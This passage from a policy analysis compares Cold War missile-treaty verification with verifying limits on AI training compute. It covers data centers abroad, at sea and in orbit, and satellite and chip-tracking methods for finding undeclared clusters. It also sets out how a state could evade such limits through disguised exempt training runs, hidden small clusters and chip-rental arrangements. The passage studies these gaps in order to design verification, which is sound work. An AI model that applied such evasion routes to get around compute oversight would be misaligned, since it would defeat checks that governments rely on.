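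Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. By the usual American standard for verification, based on detecting militarily significant violations, the United States could have tolerated it for a while. But Mattis also warned that ignoring the violation could undermine other arms control agreements.

The public had to take much of the American case on trust. The United States said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. But it did not publish the dates and distances of individual flights, or the data connecting the long flights to the short ones. Officials told Ryan they were protecting their methods and sources. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information in order to learn how the United States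 had detected the violation.

NATO governments saw more of the evidence than the public did, and in December 2018 their foreign ministers concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Their agreement is evidence that the classified case was persuasive, but it is not independent confirmation, because they relied at least partly on American briefings.

### No right to inspect the missile

The INF Treaty had no end date, but Article XI allowed inspections for only 13 years. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two countries destroyed the last of their declared missiles and about seven years before the disputed tests began.

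Even the old inspections might not have exposed the 9M729. Inspectors could visit only bases and support facilities that the two countries had listed, and could not enter missile factories. American monitors stood outside the plant at Votkinsk, but that arrangement was for ballistic missiles. Podvig believed the treaty listed the disputed Kapustin Yar site as a research and development launch site, a category that Article VII exempted from inspection. START I's rules on test notices and telemetry did not help either, because they covered ballistic missiles.

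The treaty's Special Verification Commission met when either side asked, but it could not order anyone to show anything. It did not meet between October 2003 and November 2016. The November 2016 meeting and another in December 2017 made no progress on the dispute.

At talks in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In return, Russia wanted the United States to show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, an under secretary of state, argued that inspecting a missile would not confirm how far it could fly.

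Thompson was right that a quick look would not have been enough. Measuring the fuel tank, engine and weight would have allowed a better estimate of range, but only for the missile on display, which Russia would have chosen. A useful inspection would have let the Americans pick a missile from a deployed battalion and compare it with Russia's records of the earlier flights.

Stronger inspection rights might have settled the facts sooner but might not have saved the treaty. In 2007, Russia's defense minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy intermediate-range missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation when he announced the US withdrawal.

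### The missile after 2019

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected this moratorium because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin offered to allow inspections in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to show that it had no 9M729s. In exchange, he wanted visits to the American missile-defense sites in Romania and Poland. Inspectors could have checked whether the missiles were in Kaliningrad without determining how far they could fly.

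Russia ended the moratorium on August 4, 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. These included the Typhon, a ground launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. Liang notes that the US Army had taken it to the Philippines for exercises. The Typhon makes Russia's old concern about the Mk-41 seem less far-fetched, though it does not show that the launchers in Romania could have fired Tomahawks as installed.

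A week later Reuters (2025) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the moratorium had covered only deployment, and that Russia had used the time to develop such missiles and build "a fairly substantial arsenal." But *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*, from the state news agency TASS, had described the moratorium as a pledge not to manufacture the missiles either.

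The best public evidence about the 9M729's range came from the war in Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said that one missile flew more than 1,200 km on October 5, two and a half times the range Russia had claimed.

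Reuters also reviewed photographs of debris marked "9M729" from a strike that day on Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at Middlebury College, found the parts consistent with the missile. This evidence strongly supports the American account of the missile's range, but it is not quite conclusive about the missile Russia displayed in 2019, because Russia could have changed the design or added fuel after the treaty ended.

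UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile* reports that debris with the same marking was found at a school in Kyiv after an attack on May 24, 2026. The strike adds little evidence about the missile's range, since Russia's shorter-range missiles can also reach Kyiv.

### Recognizing permitted AI training

The American and Russian governments both knew that Russia tested missiles at Kapustin Yar, but they disagreed about what those missiles were. An AI agreement could lead to a similar dispute over a declared data center if inspectors could not tell whether the training there was of a kind the agreement permitted.

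Suppose an agreement limits the training of general-purpose models to 10²⁴ operations but allows larger runs for narrow scientific models, such as weather models. A developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations as weather research, but includes enough ordinary text and code to give the model general abilities. It then uses another 10²³ operations to turn that model into a general assistant. The first run would be legal if the model were narrow, and the second would be legal if it started from scratch. Inspectors would have to show that the second run started from the first run's model, much as the United States had to connect two sets of missile flights.

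Monitors could make this easier by keeping a sealed copy of every model trained under the exemption and comparing it with the starting point of later runs. They would need to compare the numbers in the models directly, because a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, changes completely if a single number in the file changes. Even a full comparison could miss a new model trained on the first one's answers, since its numbers might not resemble the original's.

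Defining the exemption by the training data would be better than defining it by the developer's purpose. Monitors could check that the data contained temperatures, pressures and wind speeds, with no general text. They would have to sample it throughout the run, because a developer could add other data later. An agreement could also borrow from the INF Treaty's rules for research rockets by limiting exempt runs to listed halls with a capped number of chips and requiring developers to announce each run in advance.

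If monitors from both countries collected the samples together, either government could use the samples in a dispute without revealing its intelligence sources. But many permitted uses have no distinctive data. For example, a model for translating documents needs the same kind of text as a general assistant. A government would also probably refuse to let foreign monitors sample the data for a military model.

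## Bases abroad, at sea and in orbit

The INF Treaty applied to American and Soviet missiles wherever they were, and about 600 of them were in allied countries. START I, which covered longer-range weapons, avoided this complication by requiring each side to keep its bases on its own territory. AI companies already run data centers in many countries, and a few have tried putting servers under the sea or in orbit.

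### What the treaties ruled out

Each side promised in Article V, paragraph 28, of START I not to base its strategic arms outside its national territory. The ABM Treaty had set the precedent in 1972 by banning ABM systems abroad and their transfer to other states.

A base meant a permanent home, so submarines could still patrol the oceans. American missile submarines also used a base at Holy Loch, Scotland, from 1961 to 1992. The United States closed it before START I took effect.

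Paragraph 18 ruled out several places that belong to no country. Neither side could produce, test or deploy:

- ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 km for surface ships or free-floating launchers
- launchers for ballistic or cruise missiles on the seabed, or on the beds of lakes and rivers
- systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, or into part of an orbit

These bans went further than the general treaties on the same subjects. The 1971 Seabed Treaty let a country put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of its own coast, but START I banned them from the whole ocean floor. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred nuclear weapons from orbit but did not ban their development, and it arguably allowed the Soviet system that sent a warhead only part of the way around the Earth.

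The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) had already included nearly the same bans for ships, the seabed and orbit. It had no general ban on bases abroad, though each side promised not to get around its limits through other states. A protocol to the treaty barred both sides from deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km on land or at sea. The protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981, two years before the United States began putting such missiles in Europe.

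New START kept the ban on foreign bases and spelled out the exceptions. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), submarines could visit foreign ports, and bombers could stay abroad temporarily if their owner notified the other side. This allowed Russia to fly two Tu-160 bombers to Venezuela for a short visit in December 2018. The treaty also banned transfers of strategic arms to other countries but exempted existing cooperation, which let the United States keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain.

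New START listed permitted places, whereas START I had listed forbidden ones. Deployed ICBM launchers had to be at ICBM bases, and launchers for submarine missiles had to be on ballistic missile submarines. Listing permitted places is safer because nobody has to foresee every place where a rival might put a weapon.

### Why location mattered

One purpose was to preserve warning time. An ICBM takes about half an hour to reach another continent. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany had a range of about 1,800 km. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers that distance in

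√(2 × 1,800,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 610 seconds,

or about ten minutes. Orbital weapons could also shorten warning. A Soviet warhead traveling around the Earth could have approached the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

The bans also made it harder to hide extra missiles. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet of 25 ships, built like merchant vessels, to carry 200 Polaris missiles. Such ships would have been hard to distinguish by satellite from thousands of ordinary merchant ships, and a launcher on the seabed would have been even harder to find. Submarines hid at sea but were easier to count, because their missile tubes were fixed in place and each submarine took years to build and regularly returned to port. START I counted the tubes from the day the submarine was launched, and banned underground shelters that missile submarines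 could enter.

A treaty between two countries gives their inspectors no right to enter a third country. If the United States had put ICBMs in Turkey, it could not have promised Soviet inspectors access without Turkey's consent.

Warning time matters little for data centers, because a chip's speed does not depend on its distance from a rival. Hidden stocks and access for inspectors are serious problems for both missiles and data centers.

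### How the INF Treaty got inspectors into allied countries

The INF Treaty called the third countries involved "basing countries". A country qualified if it had any of the banned missiles, their launchers or their support structures on its territory after November 1, 1987. There were seven, five hosting American missiles and two hosting Soviet ones. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives the declared numbers for that date:

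| Host | Owner of the missiles | Missiles | Missile bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | United States | 194 | 4 |
| Britain | United States | 119 | 2 |
| Italy | United States | 108 | 1 |
| Belgium | United States | 36 | 1 |
| Netherlands | United States | 0 | 1 |
| East Germany | Soviet Union | 107 | 6 |
| Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union | 39 | 1 |

The Netherlands counted because it had a base ready for missiles that had not arrived.

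The five Western hosts gave their consent in two steps. The first was a joint agreement with the United States on December 11, 1987, three days after the treaty's signing. That agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, 1991) left the United States "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for American facilities in the host countries. The hosts promised to help with inspections but took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States needed the hosts' agreement before accepting changes to the inspection rules that affected their rights.

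Host countries also dealt directly with the Soviet Union. On December 21, 1987, Britain offered Soviet inspectors the rights they needed if the Soviet Union promised to follow the inspection rules strictly, and the Soviet ambassador gave that promise the same day (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 1991). Belgium exchanged similar notes in February 1988, and its government asked parliament to approve them together with the American agreement (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 1988).

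According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, Britain had two bases open to inspection, Greenham Common and Molesworth. Britain had to issue visas to Soviet inspectors before any inspection, within 25 days of receiving their names. It could object to anyone with a criminal record or a past expulsion, and the United States then had to keep that person off the list of inspectors.

The Soviet Union gave the United States at least 16 hours' notice of an inspection, and the United States immediately told Britain. Britain had 90 minutes after learning of the flight plan to approve a route. The team landed at Greenham Common, where British and American officials could examine its equipment together and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. The United States told Britain that the destination was Molesworth at least an hour before the team set out. Britain chose the road or air route,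 but the team had to arrive within nine hours of naming the site. British escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, according to a government answer in Hansard.

Neither side could make more than half of its yearly short-notice inspections in any one host country, so no host received more than ten a year.

Soviet inspectors visited their first two European bases, both in West Germany, on July 4, 1988. Richter reports that the first round of inspections on both sides generally confirmed the declared data. The host countries had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries to handle the visits.

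The INF Treaty did not cover missiles that the host countries owned. West Germany had its own Pershing IA missiles, and the Soviet Union would sign only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to destroy them. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria also owned shorter-range missiles. The five countries destroyed these missiles unilaterally between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspectors to confirm it.

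### American and other data centers abroad

Cheap energy, quick permits and investment from Gulf governments give companies reasons to build AI data centers abroad, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some American counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several states are considering the same. Serving foreign customers from nearby also reduces network delays.

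In the Gulf, Amazon's cloud sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were already running when Iran attacked them in March 2026. Amazon does not publish their capacity. The region's large AI campuses were still mostly plans. President Trump announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and in August 2026 Brookings still discussed what they could do "if realized". The Emirati plan was for 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, about a third of the combined computing power of all 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in November 2026. OpenAI and its partners said in 2025 that they would build 1 gigawatt of this and open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. No Gulf site was among the five largest on Epoch AI's list, so any Gulf site it covered had at most 473 megawatts.

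Southeast Asia already has a site that large, DayOne's campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. DayOne is based in Singapore and began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data center company. If American chips in such a building run a Chinese customer's model, four or five governments could have some claim to know about it, but only Malaysia could let inspectors into the country.

Host governments also have power over these sites. Brookings notes that local law may let a government demand data from a company or make it change how it operates. A host could also use American dependence on its data centers as leverage in a dispute. A right to refuse inspectors would add to that leverage, because a refusal could put the United States in breach of a treaty with China.

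### Data centers at sea

The known undersea data centers are tiny. In 2018 Microsoft sank a container with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and raised it two years later. It needed about 240 kilowatts. Chinese builders announced in October 2025 that they had finished the first 2.3 megawatts of a planned 24-megawatt undersea data center near Shanghai. In 2021 the American company Nautilus opened a floating data center of about 7 megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California.

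A capacity of 2.3 megawatts is small compared with the largest sites on land, but it could power about 3,300 H100s at 700 watts each, not counting other equipment. That is about 200 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would allow to go undeclared.

All three projects were within a country's own waters, so jurisdiction was clear. It would be less clear farther out:

| Where the chips are | Who has jurisdiction | Who could admit inspectors |
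|---|---|---|
| On the seabed or afloat within 12 nautical miles of a coast | The coastal state | The coastal state |
| On a fixed platform 12 to 200 nautical miles out | The coastal state | The coastal state |
| On a ship on the high seas | The state where the owner registered the ship | The same state |
| On a satellite | The state that registered the satellite | The same state, but only before launch in practice |

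A company could register a data center ship in a country with no interest in AI treaties. Inspectors would need that country's consent to board, even if the owner and all the customers were American. There is some precedent for obtaining consent in advance. Since 2004, the United States has made agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries that register many ships. These agreements set out how the United States can seek permission to board a ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction.

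### Data centers in orbit

Supporters of orbital data centers mainly want the sunlight. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, estimates that about 95 percent of solar energy is lost before it reaches the ground. This seems too high, because a panel in a sunny desert receives about a fifth as much sunlight, averaged over day and night, as a panel in constant sunlight in orbit. But even a fivefold gain would appeal to companies that cannot get enough power on Earth.

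Companies and governments had put very little computing power into orbit by the end of 2025. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 that November. In May, China had launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation, with a reported total of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The full plan is for some 2,800 satellites and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 500 H100-equivalents, and the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis has about 2,200 times that amount.

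Other plans are far larger. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. An orbital version of the 473-megawatt campus in Malaysia would need solar panels covering

473,000,000 ÷ (1,360 × 0.3) ≈ 1.2 million square meters,

or 1.2 square km, if the panels turned 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity. An owner would probably divide this among many satellites connected by lasers.

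Inspectors could not visit a satellite, so they would have to count its chips before launch. START I similarly counted mobile launchers as they left the factory. The chip count would stay reliable for longer than one for a data center on the ground, because adding chips would take another launch, which other countries could see.

Learning what the satellites were calculating would be much harder. Inspectors might monitor the ground stations that send them work, but some of these stations would be in other countries. NSDPI reports that China is building stations for its space program in Africa and South America. Inspectors would need the host countries' consent to access them, as with a data center on land.

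### An American campus in the Emirates

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit each country to 8 million H100-equivalents and to let each other's inspectors check. The United States has 7.8 million at home. An American company also owns a 200-megawatt campus in the Emirates, which is not a party to the agreement. If the campus matches the efficiency of Google's newest building in Omaha, about 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it has about 280,000.

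If each country declares only what is on its territory, nobody declares the campus. The United States is then within its limit, and American companies can build as many more campuses abroad as they like. If each country also declares what its companies own abroad, the United States has 8.08 million and must switch off or remove 80,000 to meet its limit.

The second rule is better, but it has to define ownership. An Emirati company might own the building while an American company owns the chips and a customer from a third country rents them. The chips should count against the country whose company can decide what they run, in this example the United States. Otherwise, the American company could avoid the limit by selling the chips to an Emirati partner and keeping control through a long contract. A large training run would need its own declaration. If a Chinese developer rented the chips for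 one, China would declare the run, but the chips would still count against the American limit.

The owner's declaration would not cover chips that the Emirates controlled. Suppose an Emirati company had another 280,000 H100-equivalents next door. These would count against neither limit, much as the INF Treaty did not cover West Germany's own missiles. A cable between the buildings could let the two sets of chips train one model. The United States could require the Emirati company to declare its chips as a condition of buying them, but China would also want to check that declaration.

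To admit Chinese inspectors, the United Arab Emirates would need agreements with the United States and China. It would promise the United States to provide visas, flight clearances and transport by fixed deadlines, and it would grant China inspection rights in return for a promise that the inspectors would follow the rules. American and Emirati escorts would accompany the team, and the American operator would open the halls and racks. The operator might worry about both Emirati and Chinese officials seeing the equipment.

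The agreement would also have to cover what happens if the Emirates turns inspectors away. The United States would still be responsible to China, as it was to the Soviet Union for its missiles in Europe. It could promise to shut down the campus within a day and keep it off until inspectors returned. But American forces controlled the missiles in Europe, whereas Emirati police could take over a commercial data center. The operator would therefore need a way to disable the chips from abroad, which the Emirates might not accept in a building it had helped pay for.

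### A ban or host consent

A ban on American and Chinese compute abroad would avoid negotiations with hosts and deny them a veto over inspections. It would also suit governments worried about foreign control of their most valuable chips. But it would be harder to enforce than the ban on foreign missile bases. An American ICBM in the Emirates would be an obvious breach, because the Emirates has no ICBMs of its own. A data center there could legally belong to an Emirati company, and satellite images cannot show who controls the chips.

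For the ban to work, both countries would probably also have to stop selling advanced chips abroad, since a company could otherwise sell its chips and rent them back. The missile treaties paired their bans with limits on transfers for a similar reason. Ending chip sales would cut most of the world off from hardware it uses for ordinary business, and would give other countries a strong reason to build their own chips outside the agreement.

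A rule that owners declare their sites and hosts admit inspectors is therefore more practical for sites on land. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier case because the hosts were allies of one side or the other and the missiles were due to be eliminated within three years. A Gulf government could expect to host data centers for decades and might want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The agreement should make the host's consent to inspections a condition of building or expanding a site, because the owner has much less leverage once the chips are there.

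A ban on large clusters is more promising on the high seas, where no company is known to have one to give up. Similarly, neither side had launchers on the seabed to give up when START I banned them there. Orbital clusters are also still small, but SpaceX's application suggests that a ban could soon require companies to give up much more. Counting chips before launch would still allow the use of orbital power, but inspectors could not check the chips in person once they were running.

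## Finding data centers that were not declared

A country could declare 50 data centers accurately and leave out a 51st. Inspectors would confirm the 50 without learning about the other one, so the value of a list depends on the chance of finding a site left off it. START I gave neither side a right to inspect an unlisted building just because it looked suspicious. An AI agreement would need such a right, and inspectors could use it only after someone had noticed the building.

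### Signs visible from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to look for data centers without the suspected country's consent, including satellites, monitoring of power consumption, customs data and financial intelligence.

Satellites are useful mainly because they can show a data center's cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and removing that heat from a large data center usually requires bulky equipment on the roof or beside the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the cooling units as rectangular boxes with fans on top. The method also involves looking for rows of backup generators and for a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely has them all.

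Infrared images can add evidence that a site is running. A working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, because its chips run constantly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings.

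Data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records, because aluminum smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw similarly large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials had identified 137 with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or spies, to see these records.

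Public records can also help find data centers. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need air-quality permits, which give the number and capacity of the generators. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements can reveal more. These records work well for finding a site that a company is building openly in Texas, but a government building a secret site would have no reason to publish its permits.

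### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI combines these sources to estimate how much computing a site can do. News reports, company statements or permits usually lead its researchers to a location. They then buy satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial cooling products converts the count into cooling capacity. The next step is

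computing power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Finally,

number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

Suppose a site has 40 cooling units that can each remove 3 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The computing equipment can then draw 100 megawatts. Suppose also that each chip draws 1,000 watts and the equipment as a whole draws 1.74 times as much power as its chips, the ratio Epoch AI uses for some servers. The site then has room for about 57,000 chips. If each chip does the work of two H100s, that is about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

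The type of chip is often undisclosed, in which case Epoch AI guesses it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A wrong guess could greatly change the estimate of a site's computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, work out to only about 480.

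The cooling model also has errors. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. The model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same values, so this is not an independent test. A separate analysis found that about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

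One of the method's best checks comes from Google's campus in Omaha, where seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion. But the method can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for the building.

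Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, the hub's database had grown to cover an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

This share is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Some of the missing compute is therefore in places it did not try to cover. But many of the sites it found belong to companies that had announced them, so its success is weak evidence of how often researchers would find a site that a government wanted to keep secret.

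### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what outsiders could learn about two known sites. One was a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the start of work on October 15, 2024, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

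On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures." The planned opening was also delayed, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

The second site was xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, one of them 150 megawatts. A third looked about the same size as that one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility's later statements supported this. Epoch AI estimated the site's total power from its cooling equipment at 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published figure of 300 megawatts but is too wide for enforcing a tight limit.

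Aerial photographs of Colossus also showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Comparing the number of large outdoor machines with the number permitted is close to how countries used satellites to monitor missile launchers.

The images could not show how many chips either building held, what type they were or what they were computing. Pictures taken during construction can sometimes suggest how the owner will arrange the racks, but a roof soon covers the floor. Even outdoor equipment can mislead, because a nearby substation may serve another customer.

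The analyst knew where both sites were, which is a more serious limitation for a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that even a very large data center may look too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing its location, and that smaller ones may be in existing offices or industrial buildings. The case studies therefore show that satellites can check a declaration, but not that they can find a data center missing from it.

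### How small a cluster observers could find

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues give a rough scale of how hard chip clusters are to find. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. These are their judgments and do not come from a trial search.

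The table converts each size to power at about 1 kilowatt per H100, a round figure that includes the chip's share of its server. It also shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's two training limits, the 10²² operations at which supervision starts and the 10²⁴ at which the ban starts:

| H100s | Power (megawatts) | Difficulty of finding it | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
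|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Easy | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | Probably fairly easy | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.016 | Likely to be difficult | 7.3 days | 2 years |

Some evidence suggests that data centers are harder to detect below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They attribute the difference to cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but often needs cooling towers, which only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have. The usual equipment resembles that of hospitals and hotels at 1 megawatt, and ordinary commercial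 air conditioning at 100 kilowatts.

Four misses are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with sensors and sources that outsiders lack. But the analysis assumed that nobody was trying to hide data centers. If a state were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

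There are also more lawful sites at smaller sizes. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At one visit a day, inspectors would need about one to four years to see those above 10 megawatts. They would need 27 to 82 years to see those above 0.1 megawatts, not counting other buildings that use as much power.

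More efficient chips will make undeclared data centers harder to find, because satellites detect signs of power use while the agreement limits compute. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10 megawatts already supports about 11,800 H100-equivalents rather than the 10,000 in the table, and newer chips should raise that figure.

### What a hidden cluster could do

The draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters is based on the last row of the table, and the arithmetic is right. The times in the table are for chips running at half their rated speed at 8-bit precision, a compact number format common in training. This assumption is somewhat generous to the cheater. At a quarter of the rated speed, the times would double.

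On the draft's assumption, larger clusters could do far more than 16 chips in 7.3 days or two years:

| H100s | Operations in 7.3 days | Operations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

In a week, the 10,000-chip cluster could exceed the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1. The 1,000-chip cluster would exceed the ban's limit in its second week. Analysts might never find the smaller site by satellite, and they could easily find the larger one too late unless they had noticed it during construction.

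The draft's timetable also has a gap. Governments would have 120 days to gather and declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 is expected to continue into the second year. A cluster of 100 could complete a banned run in 117 days.

How much this matters depends on what a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations could do. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they expected to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin. If danger began at 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that level, and 10,000 would need about four months. An inspectorate that could reliably find clusters of 10,000 would have a reasonable chance of preventing the worst violations. Better training methods would shrink the margin, because developers could build an equally capable model with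 less compute. The draft therefore also restricts research on such methods, but that research would be much harder to observe than a data center.

### Following the chips and the people

Sales records offer another way to find small clusters. Inspectors could add up the chips manufacturers have sold into a country and subtract those at declared sites. A large remainder would show that chips were unaccounted for, even if satellite images had revealed nothing.

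Tracing the chips already sold would still leave many unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Ownership records also don't necessarily show which building a chip is in.

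New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. If this worked, they would mostly have to search for hidden clusters of chips sold before the agreement. Governments could make that search easier by recording chip sales now, since every year of untracked sales adds to the chips they might later have to find.

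People could also reveal a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement and gives larger roles to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods also work better on big projects. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is

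1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If 20 people know about an undeclared data center and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is only 18 percent. The 1 percent is hypothetical, and independence is doubtful in a country where the same threats could silence everyone.

### Missile silos and industrial buildings

New missile silos were easy to recognize because they took 18 to 24 months to dig, usually in a missile field that satellites already watched, and had no civilian use. The main question was whether the treaty allowed them. An analyst who finds an unlisted building with large coolers must first determine whether it is a data center, and then whether it contains AI chips. In the earlier example of hidden mobile launchers, one clear sighting outside the permitted area proved a breach, whereas a sighting of an unlisted building would only justify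 a visit.

A broader declaration rule would help. If states had to declare every data center above, say, 5 megawatts, whatever chips it held, an unlisted one would be a breach even if there were no evidence about its chips. The European Union already collects reports from data centers a tenth of that size. Inspectors would still have to rule out factories and other heavy users of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that they might visit all of a country's aluminum smelters to make sure none had become a data center.

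Large data centers would be a little easier to find by satellite if they were in remote places. Epoch AI's researchers located an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by finding a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images, then recognizing buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Such a clearing stands out more in open country than in an industrial suburb. But the researchers knew which county to search from a report in The New York Times, and without that lead they would have had far more ground to cover. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square km, so a single set covering China's 9.6 million square km would cost about $144 million. A government could use its own satellites, but its analysts would still have to search the images.

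A remote site also has fewer neighbors. In Memphis, a count of turbines led to pressure on the company partly because residents complained, and local reporters and workers can provide the first hint that a site exists. Remoteness probably makes a large site somewhat easier to identify from orbit but somewhat less likely to attract attention on the ground. A remoteness rule would do almost nothing to expose small clusters, because a state willing to leave a site off its list would have no reason to obey a rule about where to put it.

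## What a declared site reveals to a rival

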